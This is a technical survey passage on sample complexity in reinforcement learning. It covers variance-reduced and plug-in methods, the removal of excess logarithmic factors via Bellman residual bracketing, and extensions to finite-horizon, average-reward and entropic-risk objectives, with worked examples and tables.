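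Variance reduction also helps on problems that are easier than the worst case. In *Instance-optimality in optimal value estimation*, Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2021) measured a problem's difficulty by the standard deviation of the accumulated one-step errors under an optimal policy, maximized over all state-action pairs and all optimal policies. They proved that, once n is large enough, no method can have an error much below this number divided by √n on both the given problem and its hardest alternative. Variance-reduced Q-learning matches this bound up to logarithms, but only with enough samples and under extra conditions on the problem's structure.

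Their example adds a second action to a chain like the one Pananjady and Wainwright simulated. The difficulty again falls from H_γ^1.5 to lower powers of H_γ as the reward after stopping approaches 1.

*Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2024) combines the recentred update with a second variance-reduction scheme. The algorithm is also minimax optimal for estimating Q⋆. For problems with one action, it adapts to the difficulty of the problem and needs the fewest samples for which such a guarantee is possible.

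### Smaller steps for larger errors

The small batches use H_γ³ samples per round, which limits the algorithm of Sidford and colleagues to ε below 1. *Truncated Variance Reduced Value Iteration* (Jin, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of samples per round to H_γ² by estimating only the change since the previous iteration and adding it to a running total, instead of estimating the whole change P(v − v₀) again in each iteration.

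This alone may save nothing, because a single state's value can jump by up to u in one iteration. Suppose an action leads to any of H_γ states with equal probability, and a different one jumps in each iteration. The learner would then still need about H_γ² samples per iteration. Jin and colleagues prevent such jumps by capping the increase in every state's value at (1−γ)u per iteration. The cap does not slow the worst-case progress of value iteration, which only guarantees that an error of u falls to γu, a reduction that a step of (1−γ)u can achieve.

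Each change the learner has to estimate is now at most u/H_γ. With b samples per pair in each iteration, the errors partly cancel over H_γ iterations, so the running total is off by about √H_γ × (u/H_γ)/√b. This error has to be about u/H_γ, so b is about H_γ, and a round of H_γ iterations takes about H_γ² samples per pair. Jin and colleagues bound the error in the running total with Freedman's inequality, a version of Bernstein's inequality for sums in which each term may depend on the earlier ones.

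The algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy with about H_γ³/ε² + H_γ² samples per pair, up to logarithms, so it matches the minimax rate for ε up to √H_γ. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this comes to 20,000 samples, compared with about a million for the 2018 algorithm.

### Comparison with the plug-in method

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Memory is in numbers stored.

| Method | Samples per pair | Minimax rate for ε up to | Guarantee | Memory |
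|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Li and colleagues, 2021 | H_γ⁴/ε² | Not reached | Q⋆ | SA |
| Variance-reduced value iteration, Sidford and colleagues, 2018 | H_γ³/ε² + H_γ³ | 1 | Policy | SA |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning, Wainwright, 2019 | H_γ³/ε² + H_γ³ | 1 | Q⋆ | SA |
| Truncated value iteration, Jin and colleagues, 2024 | H_γ³/ε² + H_γ² | √H_γ | Policy | SA |
| Plug-in, Zurek and Chen, 2026 | H_γ³/ε² | H_γ | Policy and Q⋆ | Up to SA H_γ³/ε² |

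In 2018, variance reduction closed the gap in the power of the horizon for ε-optimal policies with ε between √(H_γ/S) and 1, but a gap in the logarithms remained. With a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the two logarithms in Sidford and colleagues' bound multiply to about 53, while log(SA/δ) is 20.7. At ε = 0.01 the product rises to about 190, while log(SA/δ) is unchanged. The horizon enters the first logarithm because the proof must cover the small batches of every iteration, and the second logarithm accounts for the repeated rounds and iterations.

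The plug-in method now has the better guarantee on samples, but it can take much more memory. In the same problem with ε = 1, the rate of 1,000 samples per pair gives an estimated model with up to ten billion nonzero entries. A variance-reduced algorithm averages each batch as it arrives and stores only a few numbers for each of the ten million pairs. The difference in memory is large only if actions can lead to many different states. For the machine, where each action has at most two outcomes, the estimated model takes no more space than the action-values. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a model-free method can be optimal in every regime without losing its memory advantage. None of the model-free methods in the table achieves this for ε between √H_γ and H_γ.

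The two approaches now have similar running times. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues takes time nearly proportional to its number of samples. A second version plans in a known model, where the learner can compute Pv₀ exactly, so its running time is about the number of nonzero transition probabilities plus SA H_γ², up to logarithms. Using this version as the planner in the plug-in method takes about SA(H_γ³/ε² + H_γ²) time in total. For ε up to √H_γ, planning then takes hardly longer than reading the samples. With ordinary value iteration, planning would take about H_γ times as long.

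Chen and colleagues point out that a learner can also often reuse a stored model for new tasks without collecting more data. The estimated transition probabilities do not depend on the rewards, so if the rewards change, the learner only has to plan again. A variance-reduced algorithm keeps averages of particular values, which depend on the old rewards, so it has to draw new samples unless it has stored the old ones. Zurek and Chen's theorem covers k reward functions at once if they are fixed before sampling and each has a failure probability of δ/k, which only changes the logarithm to log(kSA/δ). It does not cover a reward function that someone chooses after seeing the samples.

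## Where the logarithmic factors come from and how they were removed

Every upper bound at the minimax rate multiplies SA H_γ³/ε² by a logarithm. The lower bound for oblivious sampling contains log(SA/δ), so no analysis can remove that factor. With a million states, ten actions and δ = 0.05, log(SA/δ) is 19.1. Until 2026, the best bounds for ε-optimal policies with ε above √(H_γ/S) all had larger logarithms, one of them about 500 times as large in this example. Zurek and Chen removed the excess for the plug-in method without changing the method, so the excess came entirely from the proofs.

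### What each step of a proof adds

Bernstein's inequality bounds the one-step error of a single state-action pair. To bound the errors of all SA pairs at once, a proof allows each pair a failure probability of δ/(SA), which turns log(1/δ) into log(SA/δ). In the example, log(SA/δ) is 19.1, of which the ten million pairs contribute 16.1 and δ contributes 3.0. Doubling the number of states adds only 0.7.

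The horizon enters the logarithm through the grid of frozen values in the absorbing-MDP argument. Agarwal and colleagues apply Bernstein's inequality to each state-action pair at H_γ² frozen values, so their union bound covers SA H_γ² events. The grid can stay this small because it covers only a short interval around V⋆(s), and the interval's length shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate at which the grid spacing must shrink. A grid over all of [0, H_γ] would need more points as n grows, and since n grows as ε falls, the logarithm would then contain 1/ε.

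The 1/ε in Li and colleagues' bound comes from the random perturbation of the rewards, whose size is proportional to ε and determines how fine the grid has to be.

A grid only increases the quantity inside the logarithm, whereas repeated rounds of sampling can multiply the whole bound. Variance-reduced value iteration halves its error about log(H_γ/ε) times, and the bound of Sidford and colleagues contains log(H_γ/ε) as a separate factor. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the two logarithms in their bound are 21.4 and 2.3, and their product is 49.3.

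Proofs that expand the error repeatedly can also raise the power of the logarithm. Zurek and Chen's 2024 proof uses ℓ + 1 rounds, where ℓ = ⌈log₂ log₂(span(V) + 4)⌉. Each round can add a term as large as the main one, so the error bound grows by a factor of ℓ + 1 and the number of samples by (ℓ + 1)². The cubed logarithm in their theorem appears to come from replacing (ℓ + 1)² with two more logarithms, which is a loose bound. For γ = 0.9, (ℓ + 1)² is at most 9, while two more logarithms multiply the sample bound by about 460.

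### The upper bounds side by side

The last two columns give the logarithmic factor for a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. These values come from putting the numbers into the published formulas and do not appear in the papers.

| Method | Year | Total samples, up to a constant | ε up to | Log factor, ε = 1 | Log factor, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, for Q⋆ only, Azar and colleagues | 2012 | SA H_γ³ log(SA/δ)/ε² | 1 | 19 | 19 |
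| Plug-in, Azar and colleagues | 2013 | SA H_γ³ log(SA/δ)/ε² | √(H_γ/S) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Variance-reduced value iteration, Sidford and colleagues | 2018 | SA H_γ³ log(SA H_γ/(δε)) log(H_γ/ε)/ε² | 1 | 49 | 180 |
| Plug-in, Agarwal and colleagues | 2020 | SA H_γ³ log(SA H_γ/δ)/ε² | √H_γ | 21 | 21 |
| Perturbed or conservative plug-in, Li and colleagues | 2020 | SA H_γ³ log(SA H_γ/(εδ))/ε² | H_γ | 21 | 26 |
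| Plug-in, Zurek and Chen | 2024 | SA H_γ³ log³(SA H_γ/(εδ))/ε² | H_γ | 9,800 | 17,600 |
| Plug-in, Zurek and Chen | 2026 | SA H_γ³ log(SA/δ)/ε² | H_γ | 19 | 19 |

Azar and colleagues needed no grid and so already had the sharp logarithm, but only for estimating Q⋆ or for very small ε.

The entry for 2024 follows the summary in Zurek and Chen's 2026 paper. The original theorem has n inside the logarithm. Solving for n at ε = 1, ignoring constants, gives about 61 million samples per pair. That is about 3,200 times the number from the sharp logarithm, whereas the summary's bound would give 500 times.

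At ε = 1, the logarithmic factor in the bound for variance-reduced value iteration is 2.6 times the sharp one, while the factor in the 2020 bounds is 12% larger than the sharp one. The differences grow as ε falls. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the 2026 bound by exactly 10,000, the 2024 bound by about 18,000 and the bound for variance-reduced value iteration by about 36,000. A logarithm that contains the horizon is a bigger problem when the horizon has to grow as ε falls, as in the usual reduction from average-reward problems.

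### The inequality that needs a new proof

In the 2026 analysis, everything follows from two inequalities for one-step errors. One concerns the true optimal values V⋆ and is a standard version of Bernstein's inequality. The other concerns the optimal values V̂⋆ of the empirical MDP, which depend on the samples. For a state s and an action a, let P_sa be the true row of transition probabilities and P̂_sa the estimated one, and let P_saV be the average of V at the next state. Zurek and Chen prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, every pair satisfies

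|(P̂_sa − P_sa)V̂⋆| ≤ √(32 Var log(4SA/δ)/n) + 4H_γ log(4SA/δ)/(3n),

where Var is the variance of V̂⋆ at the next state under the true row. The inequality holds once n is at least 16γH_γ log(4SA/δ).

If the values were fixed before sampling, Bernstein's inequality would have 2 in place of 32. The values' dependence on the samples therefore changes the bound only by a constant factor and does not put the horizon or n inside the logarithm. Zurek and Chen call their technique Bellman residual bracketing.

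### Actions that the planner does not use

Suppose some action other than a is optimal in state s of the empirical MDP. Replacing a with a copy of another action then gives an MDP that has the same optimal values V̂⋆ but does not involve the samples from (s, a), so Bernstein's inequality applies directly.

In the machine example, gentle running is optimal in the empirical MDP if the operator estimates a breakdown probability of 0.3. The working state is then worth 8 and the broken state 7.2, and any other estimate above 5/18 gives the same values.

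Whether the planner uses an action depends on the samples. The proof handles this by defining two lists of values, one from the MDP without action a in s and the other from an MDP in which a is the only action in s. At least one of them equals V̂⋆, so it is enough to prove the inequality for both. The second list still depends on the samples from (s, a), and the rest of the argument deals with that dependence.

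### Two residual functions

Let V_u be the optimal values of the absorbing MDP in which state s is frozen at the value u. All its other rows come from the samples of other states. If a is the only action in s, the Bellman equation requires u to equal r(s, a) plus γ times the average of V_u at the next state. Zurek and Chen measure how far u is from satisfying this equation with two functions, one for the true row and one for the estimated row:

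φ(u) = (u − r(s, a))/γ − P_saV_u,

φ̂(u) = (u − r(s, a))/γ − P̂_saV_u.

Let û be the value of s in the empirical MDP when a is the only action there. The Bellman equation then holds exactly with the estimated row, so φ̂(û) = 0. The two functions differ by φ(u) − φ̂(u) = (P̂_sa − P_sa)V_u. Setting u = û gives

φ(û) = (P̂_sa − P_sa)V_û.

When the planner uses action a, V_û is V̂⋆, so the right-hand side is the one-step error that the proof must bound. The function φ does not depend on the samples from (s, a), but the point û does.

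Both functions are strictly increasing in u. Raising u by d raises the first term by d/γ. No entry of V_u rises by more than d, so the average of V_u at the next state rises by at most d. Each function therefore rises by at least d/γ − d = d(1−γ)/γ > 0.

Suppose the operator runs the working machine hard 1,000 times and sees 220 breakdowns. If the value of the working state is frozen at u, the broken state is worth 0.9u. The functions are then φ(u) = 0.1311u − 1.111 and φ̂(u) = 0.1331u − 1.111. The true function is zero at u₀ = 8.47, the true value of hard running, and the estimated one is zero at û = 8.35. At û, φ equals −0.017. The one-step error is also −0.017, because the estimated breakdown probability is 0.02 too high and a breakdown lowers the next state's value by 0.83.

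### Two endpoints instead of a grid

Let u₀ be the point where φ(u₀) = 0. The proof takes a margin B equal to twice the margin that Bernstein's inequality gives at u₀:

B = 2√(2 Var₀ log(1/δ′)/n) + 2H_γ log(1/δ′)/(3n).

Here Var₀ is the variance of V_u₀ at the next state, and δ′ is the failure probability allowed at each endpoint. The endpoints u₋ and u₊ satisfy φ(u₋) = −B and φ(u₊) = B. They depend on the true row and on the samples from other states, but not on the samples from (s, a). The learner could not compute them, but only the proof uses them.

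1. By Bernstein's inequality at u₋, φ̂(u₋) is very likely to exceed φ(u₋) by at most B. Since φ(u₋) = −B, φ̂(u₋) is at most 0.
2. The function φ̂ is increasing and equals 0 at û, so u₋ ≤ û.
3. In the same way, Bernstein's inequality at u₊ gives û ≤ u₊.
4. The function φ is also increasing, so φ(û) lies between φ(u₋) = −B and φ(u₊) = B.

The one-step error is therefore at most B in absolute value. If φ never falls to −B between 0 and H_γ, the proof sets u₋ = 0, which is a lower bound on û. It treats the upper endpoint similarly.

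For the machine, with a 1% failure probability at each endpoint, B is 0.096 and the endpoints are 7.74 and 9.20. The estimate û = 8.35 lies between them, and the error of 0.017 is well within the margin.

The proof requires an error bound only at û. Bracketing gives this bound using two points, whereas a grid bounds the error at every frozen value in an interval. With bracketing, the number of events in the union bound is therefore a constant times SA, regardless of the horizon.

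### Comparing variances at different frozen values

The margin B contains the variance of V_u₀, but Bernstein's inequality at u₋ involves the variance of V_u₋. The proof therefore also requires the two standard deviations to be close, which Step 1 leaves out.

When the frozen value changes from u to v, V_u changes by at most |u − v|, and so does the standard deviation. However, φ may change by as little as |u − v|(1−γ)/γ. Since φ changes by B between the endpoints, the standard deviation could differ by as much as γH_γB. For this difference to be harmless, n would have to be of order H_γ² log(1/δ′), the same threshold that limited the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues to ε up to √H_γ.

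Zurek and Chen replace this argument with a variance-transfer inequality:

Var(V_v − V_u) ≤ γ²H_γ(φ(v) − φ(u))²/4.

To prove it for v = u + d, let m be the average increase in the value of the next state. Each possible increase lies between 0 and d, so its variance is at most m(d − m). The change in φ is

φ(v) − φ(u) = d/γ − m = ((d − m) + (1−γ)m)/γ.

A sum of two nonnegative numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the change in φ is at least (2/γ)√((1−γ)m(d − m)). Squaring and rearranging gives the inequality. The variance can be large only if some next states gain much more than others, in which case m is well below d and φ changes a lot.

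In the machine example, raising the frozen value by d raises the value of the next state by d if the machine keeps working and by 0.9d if it breaks. The standard deviation of this increase is 0.04d. The variance-transfer inequality gives an upper bound of 0.19d, while the argument it replaces gives 1.18d.

With the sharper inequality, the standard deviations at u₋ and u₀ differ by at most γ√H_γ B/2. When n is at least 2γ²H_γ log(1/δ′), this difference adds at most B/2 to the margin at u₋. The margin at u₀ is the other B/2, which is why the definition of B contains a factor of two. Applying the inequality again replaces the variance at u₀ with the variance at û, which doubles the bound again and gives the constant 32.

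### A shorter path to the policy

The loss of the learned policy π̂ is at most the planner's tolerance plus the evaluation errors of π⋆ and π̂. Suppose for simplicity that the planner is exact. The evaluation error of π̂ is then γ times the accumulated one-step errors on V̂⋆ along a trajectory in the true MDP. By the bracketing and Cauchy–Schwarz inequalities, the main part of this error is of order √(H_γLX/n), where L = log(SA/δ) and X is the largest accumulated variance of V̂⋆ along such a trajectory. If X is of order H_γ², the error has the desired order √(H_γ³L/n).

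The total-variance bound does not apply directly, because V̂⋆ is a value function of the empirical MDP while the trajectory comes from the true one. Agarwal and colleagues handled this mismatch with an argument that requires about H_γ² samples per state-action pair.

Zurek and Chen bound X directly. In the true MDP, V̂⋆ satisfies the Bellman equation for π̂ except for the one-step error:

γP_π̂V̂⋆ = V̂⋆ − r_π̂ − γ(P̂_π̂ − P_π̂)V̂⋆.

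They substitute this into the variance, which is the average of the squared values minus the square of their average. When they add up the variances along a trajectory, the squared values from successive steps add up to at most zero. What remains is

X ≤ 2H_γ²/γ² + (2H_γ/γ) × (accumulated one-step errors).

The accumulated one-step errors are again of order √(H_γLX/n), plus a smaller term. With x = √X, the inequality has the form x² ≤ c + bx, where c is of order H_γ² and b is of order H_γ√(H_γL/n). This bounds x for any b, because x² grows faster than bx. Once n is a large enough multiple of H_γL, b is at most of order H_γ, so X is of order H_γ², as required.

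For π⋆, the same argument works with the two MDPs swapped, so errors on V⋆ accumulate along a trajectory in the empirical MDP. The proof needs no inequalities for V², V⁴ or other auxiliary lists, so it avoids the extra logarithms that they introduced.

The argument also slightly improves the guarantee for evaluating a fixed policy. The 2020 bound of Li and colleagues contains log(S log(eH_γ)/δ), which Zurek and Chen replace with log(4S/δ) for deterministic policies.

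### The 2026 theorem

Zurek and Chen's main theorem for discounted problems combines these pieces. With probability at least 1−δ, every policy π̂ whose value in the empirical MDP is within 1/((1−γ)n) of optimal from every state satisfies V^π̂ ≥ V⋆ − η in every state, where

η = 37√(log(16SA/δ)/((1−γ)³n)).

The same η bounds the error in Q̂⋆. The theorem also covers randomized policies. Policy iteration can find an exactly optimal policy of the empirical MDP in on the order of SA H_γ log H_γ steps.

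Setting η = ε gives a requirement of

n ≥ 1,369 H_γ³ log(16SA/δ)/ε²

for every ε up to H_γ. The theorem has no separate minimum sample size. Its proof does require n to be at least a multiple of H_γ log(SA/δ), but for smaller n the bound exceeds H_γ and is true of any policy. With a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, η falls below H_γ = 10 only when n exceeds about 300,000.

A refinement replaces one factor of the horizon with the span of V⋆, which helps when all states have similar values. The bound becomes

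√(4,608 H_γ² × (span of V⋆) × log(8SA/δ)/n) + 704 H_γ² log(8SA/δ)/n.

Unlike the 2024 bound, this one does not contain the span of the estimated values. It is consistent with the 2024 example in which a large estimated span leads to a bad plug-in policy, because the effective horizon in that example is n², which makes the last term larger than H_γ.

### How large the constants are

For ε = 1, the theorem requires about 30 million samples per pair in the running example. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises this only to 32 million. With 30 million samples, the planner's tolerance is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which value iteration reaches in about 190 rounds. These sample counts and those below are not in the papers. They come from putting the example's numbers into the theorems.

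Most of the constant 1,369 comes from the product 32 × 9 × 4 = 1,152, and smaller terms and rounding account for the rest. The 32 comes from the bracketing inequality, the 9 from the bound on the accumulated variance, and the 4 from adding the evaluation errors of π⋆ and π̂ as if they were equally large. The proof gives a much smaller error for π⋆, and using that smaller value would reduce 1,152 to about 450. For a single deterministic policy chosen before sampling, the same method guarantees an error of at most 1 with about 340,000 samples per state.

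The lower bound contains a factor of 1/96 and applies to a learner whose loss is at most ε/27, so its constant in terms of the learner's accuracy is 1/(96 × 27²), or 1/69,984. The upper bound's constant is 1,369, nearly 10⁸ times larger.

In the running example, the lower bound applies only to accuracies up to about 0.19. At that accuracy, the lower bound is 7 samples per pair and the upper bound is about 870 million. Part of this gap comes from rounding in the lower bound. Zurek and Chen's claim to have resolved the sample complexity "up to constant factors" therefore describes how it scales with S, A, H_γ, ε and δ under oblivious sampling, not how many samples a particular problem needs.

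The 2020 and 2024 theorems do not specify their constants, so the factor of 500 compares only the logarithms, not the total numbers of samples the theorems require. For the two-state machine with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.04, the 2026 theorem requires about 63 million samples per pair and the refinement about 19 million, although a hundred are enough.

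## Finite horizons, average reward and risk-sensitive goals

Discounting is one of several ways to score a stream of rewards. A task may end after a fixed number of steps, run forever with no reason to prefer early rewards to late ones, or involve bad outcomes that matter more than their effect on the average. In each case the learner can estimate the transitions as before and change only the planner, but it needs a very different number of samples.

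### A fixed number of steps

In a finite-horizon problem, the learner adds up the rewards of H steps without discounting, so values lie between 0 and H. If the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, the learner estimates a separate model P̂_h for each step h, using n samples for every combination of state, action and step.

The planner works backwards from the last step, where it takes the action with the highest reward. At each earlier step h, it adds each action's reward to the estimated average of the next step's value, V̂_(h+1), and takes the action with the highest total. Li and colleagues' 2020 proof for this setting relies on this order. The planner computes V̂_(h+1) only from samples for steps after h, so these values are independent of the samples for step h. Bernstein's inequality therefore applies to their estimated average as if the values had been fixed in advance,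 and the proof does not need the absorbing MDPs used in proofs for discounted problems.

Suppose the operator runs the machine for three steps and draws separate samples for each step. At step 3, a working machine is worth 1 and a broken one 0. At step 2, running a working machine hard and running it gently are both worth exactly 1.8, so the planner's choice between them depends on the samples. In discounted problems, Li and colleagues needed reward perturbation or a conservative planner to deal with such ties. Here the tie is harmless because, whichever action the planner picks at step 2, the resulting values are independent of the samples for step 1.

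As in discounted problems, the total-variance argument limits the accumulated standard deviation, here to order H^1.5. Li and colleagues prove that the plain plug-in method finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ if n is at least a constant times

H³ log(SAH/δ)/ε²

for each combination of state, action and step. The guarantee covers every ε up to H. The best previous analysis of the method covered only ε up to √H and needed at least about H² samples per combination, where H is now enough.

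There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, so the total number of samples is of order SAH⁴/ε², which is the minimax rate up to logarithms for a fixed δ. With a million states, ten actions, H = 10 and ε = 1, this is 1,000 samples for each of 100 million combinations, or 100 billion samples. That is ten times the total for the discounted problem with the same effective horizon, because the learner has to estimate ten models instead of one. Many results for games also allow the transitions to vary by step, and their totals include the same extra factor of H.

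If the transitions are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples and may save this factor. But V̂_(h+1) and P̂_h then come from the same samples, so the simple independence argument no longer works.

### Gain, bias and diameter

For tasks with neither a natural end nor a natural discount factor, the usual goal is to maximize the gain ρ, the long-run average reward per step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gain does too. A policy is ε-optimal if its gain is within ε of the best possible from every starting state. If the operator always runs the machine hard, it works five sixths of the time and the gain is 0.833, compared with 0.8 for running it gently.

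The starting state still affects the total reward. The optimal bias h⋆(s) is the limit of V⋆(s) − ρ⋆/(1−γ) as γ approaches 1, where ρ⋆ is the optimal gain. It measures how much more total reward the learner collects by starting in s than by receiving ρ⋆ at every step. The bias span is the difference between the largest and smallest values of h⋆. A broken machine yields no reward for one step before it works again, so the span is 0.833.

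The diameter D is the longest expected time to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. The machine goes from broken to working in one step. Going from working to broken takes five steps on average, even if the operator always runs it hard, so D = 5.

The span is never larger than the diameter, because a learner in a poor state can travel to a better one in at most D steps on average and loses at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way. The span can be much smaller than the diameter. If hard running broke the machine only once in a thousand steps, the diameter would be 1,000 and the span would still be just under 1.

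An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating. A weakly communicating MDP may also have states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Belomestny and colleagues define the average-reward problem under the stronger condition that the influence of the starting state fades at a common rate under all policies. The span is then at most a constant times the time this influence takes to fade, so guarantees stated in terms of the span also apply to their setting.

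The simulation identity has a counterpart for the gain, in which one-step errors are averaged over time instead of accumulated over a horizon. If a policy has the same gain from every state, the error in its estimated gain is the long-run average, in the empirical MDP, of the one-step errors on its bias, (P̂_π − P_π)h^π. In the true MDP, the average one-step variance is at most twice the span, because of a cancellation like the one behind the total-variance bound. This suggests an error of order √(span/n), and Zurek and Chen proved a bound of this order in 2024, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 samples, the standard error in the gain of hard running is about 0.009.

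### Discounting with a horizon that grows

A learner can find a policy with a high gain by solving a discounted problem with a long horizon. The discounted value is roughly ρ⋆H_γ plus the bias, so dividing it by H_γ gives the gain with an error of order span/H_γ. An error of ε requires a horizon of about span/ε. The learner then needs a policy whose discounted value is within about εH_γ of optimal.

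The minimax rate for discounted problems gives H_γ³/(εH_γ)² = H_γ/ε² samples per pair. With H_γ = span/ε, this equals span/ε³, which has one factor of 1/ε too many. The refined theorem replaces one factor of the horizon with the span and gives H_γ² × span/(εH_γ)² = span/ε².

The horizon and its logarithm both grow as ε falls. If H_γ is proportional to √n, a factor of log H_γ in the sample bound turns an error of order 1/√n into one of order √(log n/n). Minimum sample sizes also cause trouble, because H_γ² is then proportional to n. Up to logarithms, the 2013 guarantee for the plug-in method requires n to exceed S H_γ², and the 2020 guarantee requires n to exceed H_γ².

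The theorem that Zurek and Chen proved in November 2026 has neither problem. Suppose the MDP is weakly communicating and the learner knows a number M that is at least the bias span. It sets the effective horizon to √(nM/log(8SA/δ)) and plans in the empirical MDP with a tolerance of H_γ/n. With probability at least 1−δ, every policy that meets the tolerance has a gain within

802 √(M log(8SA/δ)/n)

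of optimal. The total number of samples is therefore of order SA M log(SA/δ)/ε². Most of the constant comes from a lower-order term in the discounted theorem, which this choice of horizon makes as large as the main term. Zurek and Chen did not tune it, and they note that a different multiple of the horizon may do better.

The weakness of this route is that the learner has to know M. The learner cannot estimate the span first, because in general no number of samples polynomial in S, A and the span is enough to estimate it to within a constant factor. Setting the horizon to about √n, up to logarithms, requires no such knowledge, but Zurek and Chen's 2024 guarantee for this choice grows with the square of the span. A later method of theirs uses a statistical test to choose among about log n discount factors and achieves the span-based rate up to logarithms. Combining it with the 2026 theorem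 would leave an extra log log n term, and it is unknown whether this term is necessary.

### Planning directly for the average

The learner can also drop the discount and compute a bias-optimal policy of the empirical MDP, meaning one with the best gain and, among those, the best bias. This direct plug-in method has no parameter to set. In the 2026 analysis, Zurek and Chen prove that if the true MDP is communicating with diameter at most D, then with probability at least 1−δ every deterministic bias-optimal policy of the empirical MDP has a gain within

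54 √(D log(24S³A/δ)/n)

of optimal. The cube of S at most triples the logarithm, so the total is of order SA D log(SA/δ)/ε². The learner needs to know neither D nor the span.

The proof treats direct planning as discounted planning with γ very close to 1. There are finitely many possible empirical MDPs for a given n, so some discount factor is close enough to 1 for all of them and for the true MDP. However, the corresponding horizon has no bound in terms of S, A, D and n, so even a logarithmic dependence on it would make the guarantee useless.

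The logarithm log(SA/δ) from Bellman residual bracketing removes this obstacle, but the bracketing inequality also contains a term of order H_γ/n. Zurek and Chen replace the horizon in this term with D. They first show that the empirical MDP has a diameter of order D, using S auxiliary problems that each reward the learner only for reaching one particular state. A good value in the empirical version of one of these problems means that the learner can reach that state quickly in the empirical MDP. They then restrict the frozen values in the proof so that the value of a frozen state is never much more than D below that of the best state. This keeps the span of all the value functions in the proof at order D.

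Their matching lower bound shows that an oblivious learner needs on the order of SA D log(SA/δ)/ε² samples. It holds for accuracies ε up to 1/128 and failure probabilities δ up to ¼, and allows randomized policies. It also requires D to be at least about log S/log A, because a learner with few actions per state cannot reach every state in a few steps. The hard problems have a bias span of order D, so the bound also shows that solving the average-reward problem through a discounted one is optimal among problems with a given span.

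Zurek and Chen's 2024 paper already had a guarantee for unknown D, but for a modified method. This method alters the estimated model so that every action sends the learner to one fixed state, the anchor, with probability 1/n. Anchoring has almost the same effect as discounting with a horizon of n. It also keeps the estimated model weakly communicating when the samples miss a rare transition. The resulting bound includes the cube of a logarithm that depends on n. The paper's bound for the method without anchoring depended on a random discount factor that could be arbitrarily close to 1.

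| Average-reward method | Total samples, up to a constant | Must know |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted planning, horizon √(nM/log(8SA/δ)), 2026 | SA M log(SA/δ)/ε² | M, a bound on the span |
| Direct planning, 2026 | SA D log(SA/δ)/ε² | Nothing |
| Anchored planning, 2024 | SA D log³(SAD/(δε))/ε² | Nothing |
| Discounted planning, horizon about √n, 2024 | SA (span² + 1) log³(SA/(δε))/ε² | Nothing |

For the machine that breaks once in a thousand steps, with ε = 0.01, the span-based bound is 10,000 samples per pair and the diameter-based bound is 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the proved constants favour the direct method, and when they are included, the span-based guarantee requires fewer samples only if the diameter is at least roughly a hundred times the span.

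### Why the direct method pays for the diameter

Zurek and Chen used a two-state problem in 2024 against discounted planning with a horizon of n². The same problem shows why the direct method cannot in general replace the diameter D with the span. In state 1, the better action earns ½ + 1/n and moves to state 2 with probability 1/n. In state 2, the learner can stay and earn ½ at every step, or earn nothing and move to state 1 with probability 1/n. Staying in state 2 is optimal, with a gain of ½. The bias span is 1 and the diameter is n.

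With n samples per pair, there is about a one-in-three chance that the samples of the better action in state 1 include no transition out of that state. In the estimated model, state 1 then yields ½ + 1/n per step forever. A planner that maximizes average reward will give up ½ per step for n steps on average to get there, because the extra 1/n per step never ends in that model. In the true model, the process keeps returning to state 2, and the learned policy has a gain of only about ¼. As in the discounted version, the planner returns this policy with probability at least 1/25, however large n is.

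A learner who knew that the span was 1 would plan with a horizon of at most about √n. Over that horizon, a gain of 1/n per step is too small to make up for the wait, so the learner stays in state 2. The example is consistent with the diameter-based theorem, whose error bound exceeds 1 when D = n. Because the number of samples per pair, n, equals the diameter D in this example, it does not rule out a span-based rate for the direct method when n is much larger than D.

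### Risk-sensitive goals

The goals above all score a random outcome by its mean. A risk-averse learner may instead score a random amount X by its entropic risk,

−(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)],

where β > 0 expresses aversion to risk and β < 0 a taste for it. As β approaches 0, the score approaches the mean. Suppose X is 10 except for a one-in-ten-thousand chance of 0. The mean is 9.999, but with β = 1 the entropic risk is only 8.84. A learner who draws 1,000 samples will probably never see the bad outcome, and will then estimate the score as 10.

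In the recursive version, the learner applies this score to the next state's value at every step. The value of an action is its reward plus γ times the entropic risk of V(s′). Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the plug-in method for this goal. For small ε, their October 2026 bounds on the total number of samples are, up to logarithms,

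- SA H_γ² e^(|β|H_γ)/(β²ε²) for estimating the optimal action-values;
- the same number times the smaller of S and H_γ² for finding an ε-optimal policy.

Mortensen and Talebi had earlier proved lower bounds of order SA e^(|β|H_γ)/(β²ε²) for both tasks, so no method can avoid the exponential factor. With β = 1, this factor is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. The best previous upper bounds had twice the exponent, which makes the factor about 485 million at γ = 0.9.

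The exponential factor comes from the logarithm in the score. The learner estimates h, the average of e^(−βV(s′)), and the error in log h depends on the relative error in h. For β > 0, h can be as small as e^(−βH_γ), and rare bad outcomes can then contribute most of it. A bound based only on the range of e^(−βV) gives an error of order 1/√n, and making this small relative to the smallest possible h takes on the order of e^(2βH_γ) samples. Bahrami and colleagues use the fact that the variance must also be small when h is small. The variance divided by h² is at most about e^(βH_γ)/4, so Bernstein's inequality reduces the requirement to order e^(βH_γ). Shifting the exponents gives the same bound for β < 0.

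The total-variance argument does not help here. It relies on the total reward being a sum, so that the variance of the total splits into one-step variances. With the recursive score, the Bellman equation for a fixed action becomes

e^(−βV(s)) = e^(−βr(s, a)) × (E[e^(−βV(s′))])^γ.

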